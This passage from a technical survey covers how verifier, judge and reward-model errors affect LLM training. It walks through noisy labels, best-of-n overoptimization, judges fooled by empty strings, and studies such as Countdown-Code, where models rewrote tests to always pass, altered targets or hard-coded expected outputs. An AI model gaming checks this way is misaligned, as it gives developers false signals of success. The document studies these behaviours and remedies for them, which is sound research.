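The correction can't recover the information lost to wrong labels. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1−2δ), which is 1.25 at δ = 0.1 and 5 at δ = 0.4. In their experiments on film reviews and chat data, the corrected loss did better than plain and conservative DPO when they added noise. Developers rarely know δ, so they have to tune it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts δ at 5 to 20% for most human annotations.

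This kind of noise doesn't match the errors of a mathematics checker very well. If the checker accepts a wrong solution but never rejects a correct one, both responses in the pair are wrong, so swapping them wouldn't repair it. The error rate also varies between problems, from 5% to 49% in the example above, while the correction uses a single rate for the whole dataset.

### Random and repeatable errors

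A false-positive rate of 5% can arise in two ways. With random errors, every wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing each time the checker sees one. With repeatable errors, one particular kind of wrong solution always passes and the rest never do. For the problem with α = 0.05, the first dataset has the same share of correct solutions in both cases. Suppose the policy learns to imitate that dataset exactly, and the developer then samples and selects again:

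| Type of error | Correct at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| Repeatable | 5% | 51% | 51% |

Training on a dataset in which half of the solutions are wrong still improves this policy, because 95% of its own solutions were wrong. In the next round, the checker's random errors let through only 5% of the remaining wrong solutions, so the second dataset is much cleaner. An error that the checker misses every time passes as reliably as a correct solution, so further rounds don't remove it.

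Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar rule for GRPO with random checker errors. Training improves the policy if the checker accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, and makes it worse if the reverse is true. The difference between the two acceptance rates, J, determines how fast the policy changes. A checker with ε = 0.05 and no false negatives has J = 0.95, so the theory predicts only slightly slower improvement than with a perfect checker.

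Gupta and Joshi's experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but real runs have a limited length. Runs with J = 0.3 ended at 14.6% accuracy when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

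Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on short programming problems. In their main test, they sometimes reversed the unit-test results for a problem's whole group of rollouts. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the noise-free score of 89.0%. At 30%, it was about 2 points below the noise-free score. The uncertainty is considerable, as the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

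Reversing the rewards of a whole group keeps its rollouts consistent with each other. Every advantage changes sign, so with a reversal probability of p, the average advantage is 1−2p times the original, the same factor as in the DPO correction. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual rollouts or tests at a 10% rate, the best score fell by about 4 points. Tolerance of reversed rewards also varies between models. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its improvement on mathematics with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

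*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for training with wrong reference answers. Earlier work had used a published dataset of supposedly wrong answers to argue that models can learn from bad labels. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct and removed them. Compared with training on clean answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 1.5 points lower on average when 10% of its reference answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With half of the answers wrong, methods designed to correct for noise did no better than plain GRPO.

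The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the checker kept rewarding errors the model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang found the same kind of damage from ordinary human errors. They corrected a sample of 600 database-query problems, 62% of which had faulty labels. Models trained on the original version were 5 to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared several errors on decimal arithmetic, where they could always compute the true answer.

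| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random reversals | Slower learning, similar final level in most runs |
| Rejects correct solutions that use a common formatting symbol | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to near zero |

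The two keywords had different effects because of the text that came with them. Models that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, while models that learned to mention Python wrote code they couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the quality of the final policy. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final policy was worse. Using an exact checker for one training step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second step.

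### Checker errors in a fixed dataset

The effects of repeatable errors build up more slowly in a fixed dataset. In the arithmetic experiment with near misses, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50, because the policy had learned to produce answers close enough to pass. If a developer scores all the solutions before training, the policy gets no reward for new ones. The same process can still happen over several rounds if the developer resamples from the updated policy and scores the new solutions with the same checker.

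The tolerance for random errors may not fully carry over to a fixed dataset, where the same wrong verdict is repeated in every epoch. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so a later verdict could offset an earlier mistake. A developer can reduce these mistakes by requiring more than one passing solution per problem. At ε = 0.05 and n = 16, requiring two would cut the share of unsolvable problems that enter the dataset from 56% to 19%. But it would also exclude many difficult problems that the model can solve. For problems with α = 0.05, the share that enters would fall from 81% to 47%.

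Wrong reference answers are likely to be as harmful in a fixed dataset as in online training, because the checker compares every sample with the same wrong answer. Drawing more samples only makes it more likely that one will match that answer, as the test with zeros showed. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, correcting the reference answers worked, but adjusting the training algorithm did not.

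## Reward-model and judge errors in the selected responses

When a reward model or judge ranks the rollouts, the top-scoring response is usually a good one that the verifier also overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. A larger n gives the verifier more chances to overrate a response.

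### How far the winning score overstates quality

Write a rollout's score as its true quality plus an error, s = q + e. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_q² and σ_e². The expected quality of a response with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\; s$$

When response quality and verifier error both have a variance of 1, on average half of a response's lead in score comes from quality and half from error. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 scores averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected error is also 1.77. A perfect verifier would select a response with an expected quality of 2.51.

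Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of model on a related task. A Qwen model rewrote its own instructions four ways, and the researchers picked the version that scored highest on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average rewrite was 1 to 51% of its measured lead. The normal formula predicted this percentage with an average error of 6.4 points across settings. It was too optimistic where the true effects of the rewrites had heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal curve allows.

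### Rare, large errors

Heavy tails in the error are more damaging. As a simple example, suppose a verifier scores 99% of responses perfectly and gives the other 1% huge bonuses unrelated to quality. Any response with a bonus beats every response without one, and the largest bonus wins. The winner's expected quality is therefore 0.99ⁿ times the expected maximum of n normal draws.

| n | No errors | Normal errors, equal variances | Huge errors in 1% of responses |
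|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 2.10 | 0.05 |

More samples always help when the verifier's errors are normal, but when it makes rare huge errors, quality peaks at 20 to 30 samples and then falls back to the policy's average. The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on random pairs, would not detect this. The verifier with rare huge errors picks the better response 99% of the time and the one with normal errors only 75% of the time, yet at n = 100 the one with normal errors selects much better responses.

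Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in a response's score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of responses above a score threshold returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a normal curve, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound.

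Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 Llama 2 responses with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, but they warn that errors in practice probably depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, the verifier is noisy for responses of middling quality and exact for very good and very bad ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to middling responses.

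*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids a related failure, in which a policy trained with a KL penalty can in theory reach an enormous score while barely moving from the reference model. Under best-of-n, the expected score grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. This bound doesn't guarantee that the selected response is good.

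### Good answers at the bottom of the ranking

The lowest-scoring response is underrated for the same reason. With equal variances and n = 100, its expected quality is 1.77 below the mean, although its score averages 3.55 below. The average quality gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses is therefore half the score gap. When errors are normal, the pair is still usually in the right order. The rejected response is better in 25% of pairs at n = 2, about 11% at n = 4 and about 1% at n = 16.

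Rare large errors can also put a good answer last, such as when the verifier can't parse its notation. If this happens to 1% of responses regardless of quality, the rejected response is a misscored one in 15% of pairs at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100. Some checkers often make such mistakes. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves these answers out of the training data, but DPO trains the policy to avoid them. This may be another reason Xiao and colleagues' worst-of-200 responses worked poorly as rejected examples.

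### When more samples lower the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how n affects the quality of the selected response. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which were used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the response it scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that response.

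The gold score first rose with n and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the policy, the average gain over a single response followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

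Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as two kinds of error. Ordinary noise, as in the normal example, makes quality rise more slowly than the score and so lowers α, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute most of β to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one hardly changed where quality peaked.

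They also show the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once the proxy had 100 responses to choose from, it selected "a tornado" instead of the correct answer, "a sponge". The gold model also wrongly scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it leaves out the gold model's own departures from human judgment.

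### Softening the selection

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) looks for ways to stop before quality declines. In its toy example, quality rises with the proxy score up to the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected quality of the sample with the highest proxy score is 0.19 when n is 1, 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and 0.27 when n is 100.

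If quality rises and then falls along the score scale like this, the winner's expected quality has at most one peak as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state that any bounded true reward produces at most one turning point, but quality that rose and fell several times along the scale could produce more than one. Their HedgeTune algorithm estimates the best n from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, so the developer needs a trusted verifier to score that sample.

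They also tested a softened rule, soft best-of-n, which selects rollout i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At λ = 0 every rollout is equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the eight pen solutions, λ = 1 gives the top-scoring rollout 3 a 44% chance and the tidy but wrong rollout 8 an 18% chance. Softening lowers the chance of picking a sound solution from 100% under ordinary best-of-8 to 69%, and it helps only when the highest scores are misleading.

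In a synthetic test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking among the top 5%. With the best λ, the soft rule then achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n when using around 50 or more samples.

A more realistic test used small proxy reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with or without 25% label noise. The true reward sometimes declined at large n even with clean labels, but the decline was more pronounced with noisy labels or less training data. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so a single random response was best. Where there was a peak, soft best-of-n matched the best result of ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew, which protected against drawing too many samples.

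### Errors that a judge repeats

A judge can make the same mistake every time it sees a certain kind of response. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used to verify MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 88% of the solutions the language model accepts would be wrong at these error rates.

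Some judges even accept responses with no content, such as a lone colon or a phrase that normally opens a line of reasoning. Such strings produced these average false-positive rates:

| Judge | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

These are older models, and the rates for current judges may differ. In another test, researchers searched for strings that the judge itself was likely to generate. These strings raised the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to a response fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

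Online reinforcement learning can find and reinforce these strings. One policy trained against a susceptible judge ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. A single round of best-of-n limits this effect because it makes a response at most n times as common. Suppose an empty response always gets the top score and the policy writes one in every 10,000 rollouts. With n = 16, empty responses make up 0.16% of the selected responses. If the policy imitates its dataset exactly and the developer repeats the cycle, the share rises to 2.5%, 34% and then over 99% in the next three rounds.

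### How a preference for length reaches the policy

A bias toward long or tidy answers is a milder repeatable error, but it affects far more of the dataset. Kawabata and Sugawara (*C2*, 2026) tested verifiers on 300 pairs in which the worse response was more polished. A verifier based on Tulu3-8B picked the better response 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, and one based on Qwen3-8B did so 61.0% of the time.

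Suppose quality and length are independent, and the judge adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. If responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, the highest-scoring of 16 responses averages about 379 tokens and the lowest-scoring about 221. A policy fine-tuned on the highest-scoring responses learns to write answers of around 379 tokens, even though the extra length doesn't improve quality.

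In a best-versus-worst pair, the chosen response is the longer one about 89% of the time, so DPO also trains the model to write longer responses, with no target length at which to stop. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, the ideal DPO policy raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the power 1/β, or the tenth power at β = 0.1. A model that reached this ideal would write answers far longer than the chosen ones. A length filter like LLM-jp-4's reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

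*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how strongly models trained with DPO and similar methods extrapolate on length. Smaller models and models held closer to the reference model did so more strongly. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Win rate still declined at high divergence, perhaps more than before, so length was only part of what the models had over-learned.

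The same kind of transfer occurs with writing style. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the trained policy's responses removed 43% of its reward gain, so much of what the policy had learned was wording that the reward model scored highly.

### A better scorer

Kawabata and Sugawara tried to make the judge more accurate. In their system, C2, one model writes a checklist for each prompt and another uses it to judge the two responses. Bad checklists lowered the Qwen verifier's accuracy on the 300 pairs from 61.0% without a checklist to 49.3%. The judge therefore first decides whether the checklist is helpful, and ignores it if not.

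C2 also builds its training data by pairing the best sample with the worst. For each labelled pair of responses from UltraFeedback, the base model writes 16 checklists. The checklist that moves its judgment furthest towards the known answer becomes the chosen example, and the one that moves it furthest away becomes the rejected one.

To test C2 as a data filter, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, ran a tournament to select a pair, and trained the policy with DPO. The verifier they compared it with was trained on the same labelled pairs and also reasons before it judges, but it uses no checklists. All figures are win rates (%).

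| Policy and test | Before DPO | Pairs from the plain verifier | Pairs from C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 12.8 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Tulu3-8B, Arena-Hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 37.4 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 70.1 | 71.8 | 74.6 |

Changing only the scorer roughly doubled Tulu3's improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Kawabata and Sugawara think Qwen3 gained less because its eight responses were too similar for a better judge to make much difference. Greater resistance to style doesn't fully explain the results, because on RM-Bench, a test that controls for length and formatting, C2 raised the Tulu3 verifier's accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 6.5 for Qwen3.

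C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgment as the plain verifier. When the plain verifier used the same number of tokens to vote repeatedly, it still scored about 2 to 3 points lower than C2 on RewardBench, another test of preference judgments. Repeated voting averages out a judge's random errors but doesn't correct its consistent ones.

### Ensembles and second verifiers

An ensemble of different judges should do better than one judge voting repeatedly, but different models often make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. If that means averaging them halves a single judge's error variance, the winner's expected quality in the normal example with n = 100 rises from 1.77 to 2.05. Nine independent judges would raise it to 2.38.

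A second verifier can also check the winners after selection. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, its score for the winner is right on average, because its errors did not affect the selection. In the normal example, the average score would drop from 3.55 to 1.77, and that drop is the full overstatement. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh test questions were enough to remove the average bias from their reported gains, although individual estimates were off by about 6 points. A second score is therefore more reliable for measuring how overrated a whole dataset is than for deciding whether to keep one response.

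Using the second verifier as a filter can still help. If two verifiers each accept a third of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only a ninth get past both. If they make identical errors, the second removes nothing. Combining different kinds of verifier is therefore better. In one comparison, verifiers that write out a judgment were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score stayed robust.

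If the developer keeps sampling until a response passes both verifiers, the second verifier becomes part of the selection and is no longer an independent check. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a winner on half of the test questions and accepting it only if it beat the current version on the other half. Over complete runs, this did no better than accepting every measured improvement, so an extra check does not guarantee a better final result.

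### Keeping n moderate

When gains follow Gao and colleagues' curve, drawing fewer samples than the peak number sacrifices little. At a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, the gain is three quarters of its maximum, whatever the values of α and β. In the example with a peak at 147 samples and a maximum gain of 1, six samples give 0.74, 16 give 0.90, and 100,000 give only 0.61.

The best n depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached at any n. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well.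 The pattern also held when random label noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, the KL divergence should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so the useful number of samples per prompt, n, grows roughly as a power of M. A developer with few comparisons should therefore draw fewer samples per prompt.

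## Cheating solutions left in filtered coding data

A wrong solution passes a mathematics checker only if it happens to end on the right answer, but in a coding task the policy can sometimes pass by editing the test. Countdown-Code, a small test environment from March 2026, shows how a few such solutions left in supervised data affect a model that the developer then trains with reinforcement learning.

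### A puzzle in two files

Each task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the given numbers, using each exactly once. The model receives a solution file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and a test file with a function that checks the expression. It returns both files in full and earns the reward if the returned test passes.

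One puzzle gives 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57. An honest solution is 83 − 10 − 96/6. Two trained models missed it and cheated in different ways:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function so that it always returned "True", and left the expression empty.
- Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct left the test alone and changed the target in the solution file to 175, which is what its expression, 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, came to.

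The original numbers and target are known, so a program can check every expression against them and measure true success exactly. A solution that passes the returned test but fails this check must have changed one of the files. Most coding tasks have no exact check, because even a large set of hidden tests can miss a bug.

### About 187 cheating traces

Countdown-Code used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write about 16,000 solutions with their reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned tests. About 1.2% of these (roughly 187) had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat.

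This is pass-filtered data from a teacher rather than best-of-n data from the policy in training, so it can contain tricks that the student has never used. If the policy never edits the test, its own samples will never include an example of that, however many rollouts the developer draws.

Sampling from the policy is not necessarily safer, though. Suppose a policy edits the test in one rollout in a thousand. With n = 16, about 1.6% of the problems it cannot solve would still yield a passing solution, and all of those solutions would be cheats. False positives are concentrated on the hardest problems, as they are with mathematics checkers.

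### What reinforcement learning did with them

Most models did not learn to cheat when the developers applied GRPO without the supervised stage. When supervised training on the filtered traces came first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of about 96% during GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero despite the contaminated data. In the models that cheated, the true success rate levelled off or fell at about the time cheating became common.

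The supervised stage also determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the teacher's traces, consistently overwrote the test. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the numbers or the target instead.

The developers also built three datasets of 2,000 traces each, with 100, 200 or 400 cheating traces (5%, 10% or 20%). The original dataset had a similar number of cheating traces but was almost eight times as large. Because the three new datasets are the same size, the number and share of cheating traces rise together, so comparing these datasets can't separate the two effects.

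The cheating spread to two other sets of Python problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, where the models could again see and edit the tests. A language model judged which passing solutions were cheats.

| Model | HumanEval, before reinforcement learning | HumanEval, after | LeetCodeDataset, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (untrained) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (untrained) | 38% | 14% |
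| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after supervised training) | 17% | 10% |

On HumanEval, the models mostly hard-coded the expected outputs. One solution to a sum-of-squares problem returned 14 for the visible input [1, 4, 9] and 0 for any input not in the tests. The models had apparently learned a general tendency to pass tests by any means, as well as the specific trick in the training data. The percentages are the share of passing solutions that cheat, so they would also rise if a model solved fewer problems without cheating. The judge's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

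### Why a rare trick can take over

A cheating solution that passes the verifier gets the same reward as a correct one, so it is not obvious why reinforcement learning should favour cheating. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) attribute the advantage to the model using the same weights for all problems.

Take a response that the policy writes equally often on every problem, and let u be the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it. If the policy's overall pass rate is V, a basic policy-gradient update weights a passing rollout by 1 − V and a failing one by −V. Averaged over problems, the push on this response is

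$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 40%, a trick that works on every problem gets a push of +0.6, and one that works on a tenth of them gets −0.3. Overwriting the test works on every puzzle, so its push stays positive until the pass rate reaches 100%. A correct expression fits only its own puzzle, so the other puzzles add little to its push. The formula covers only one part of the update under simplified conditions, and Li and colleagues found that other parts were about as large.

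They tested the idea on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed. About 13% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. In a related experiment that gave each problem a separate copy of the network, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

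The learning rate also affects whether the share rises or falls, and the network is tiny. Li and colleagues present their explanation of Countdown-Code as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect there.

The same account would explain why ordinary bugs behave differently. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on Python tasks that had about three tests each. Some wrong programs passed, but each error was specific to its task. The share of these programs did not grow over 400 steps in two model families, and it declined in the third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Replacing the original tests with about a hundred others per task improved held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points.

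A policy's initial cheating rate is a poor predictor of when cheating will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each run, they noted the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated. Some policies that cheated more at the start reached this point later than others that had hardly cheated. It came earlier with more rollouts per prompt or with problems ordered from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues used a few small runs to build a simulator for comparing training orders in advance. The orders chosen with it roughly doubled the number of steps before cheating took over.

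### Habits of style

Reinforcement learning also changes how often a policy uses harmless habits from earlier training. Based on a controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) attributes such changes to selection, in which the policy learns which of its existing reasoning patterns work on which problems. The policy doesn't always settle on the pattern that was most common at the start. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes a 150-million-parameter model that switched within one epoch to a solution format it had initially used less often. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks from supervised data through the later stages of training Tülu 3, an open model family. Some quirks grew stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

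OpenAI found a loop of this kind in its own models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". Use of the word also grew in responses without the personality.

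OpenAI then found many such answers in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It describes a cycle in which a reward makes a phrase more common in rollouts, and supervised training on those rollouts makes the next model more likely to produce it. To break the cycle, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes and still overused the words. This verifier artefact was easy to search for once someone had noticed it, but a subtler preference would not be.

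### Removing, penalising or permitting the cheating

Countdown-Code compared remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models most prone to cheating. Every remedy brought cheating below 20%, but they differed in how much honest problem-solving they preserved.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating traces before supervised training | Whether each trace truly succeeded, checked once | About 78%, the highest |
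| Reduce the reward for cheating | Whether each new rollout tampered with a file | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Forbid tampering in the prompt | What the loophole is | Near 40% with mild wording, zero with strict wording |
| Permit tampering in the prompt during training only | What the loophole is | Drops early, then partly recovers |

Filtering needs the exact check only once, on a fixed dataset, while rewarding true success directly would need it on every rollout throughout training. In this task, comparing the returned files with the originals would also find every cheat, though it might flag a few harmless edits.

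The penalty gives a cheating solution a reward of 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, while an honest success still gets 1 and a failure 0. Larger penalties worked better, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the penalty when no rollout succeeds honestly. If one of eight rollouts cheats and the other seven fail, the cheat's advantage is 2.65 even at p = 0.75, the same as with no penalty. If one of those seven instead solves the puzzle honestly, the honest solution's advantage is 2.56 and the cheat's is only 0.28. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the policy solving a fair number of problems honestly. The effect also carried over to other tasks, where the strongest penalty cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

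The last remedy in the table is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced for supervised training in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and leaves it out when the model is in use. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when asked. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only hard-coded solutions. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

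In Countdown-Code, the added text told the policy how to override the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with that text in the prompt and almost never without it. True success probably dropped early because a policy that takes the shortcut on nearly every training problem gets little practice at solving them.

In a separate experiment by Wichers and colleagues, on models that agree with users' wrong answers, changing the prompt's wording from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that the method protects only partially against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

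When no exact check exists, a developer can try to identify cheating traces by how training on them would change the model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the weight changes that each trace would cause, compress them into a short vector and sort the vectors into two clusters. A reviewer (a strong language model in their tests) reads 16 examples from each cluster and labels the whole cluster as cheating or honest. On coding problems whose prompts leaked the answer, the method scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines missed cheats and false alarms, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. Using the method to choose examples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning reduced cheating and raised true accuracy.

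The method worked less well once more than 90% of the traces were cheating, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. A dataset with 1.2% cheating traces is just as unbalanced in the other direction, so the method may work less well there too.

### Larger models and real software tasks

The Countdown-Code experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and one artificial puzzle. The cheating happened in a single turn and was easy to see in the returned files. An agent working for hours on a large codebase can cheat in subtler ways, such as looking up a published fix. Larger models may also respond differently, since Qwen and Llama models of similar sizes ended up far apart.

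When cheating solutions make up a small share of the training data, a developer may not notice the problem until reinforcement learning begins. Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions after the supervised stage, but in 17% after reinforcement learning.

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filtered real software runs from a large teacher model and stopped after supervised training. With about 500 low-quality runs, including some that had modified the tests, removed from the 14,600 passing runs, the trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks instead of 40.4%. That is three more tasks out of 500, too few to distinguish from chance. A developer who judged the filter by this benchmark alone might reasonably leave it out, and would discover the harm of doing so only if a later training stage rewarded passing the tests.

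## Coding data with every cheating answer removed

In Countdown-Code, removing the cheating traces before supervised training preserved honest problem-solving best. But removing every cheating answer isn't always enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned a model only on honest solutions, and it cheated more than before. They had sampled the solutions under one prompt and trained on them under another.

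### One wrong test case per problem

The policy was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each coding problem came with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test. To pass, the policy has to special-case its solution by writing code that recognises the test input and returns the wrong value. The researchers counted any such solution as cheating.

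They sampled with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. In it, they told the policy to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and added, "Otherwise, you won't be rewarded". With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time.

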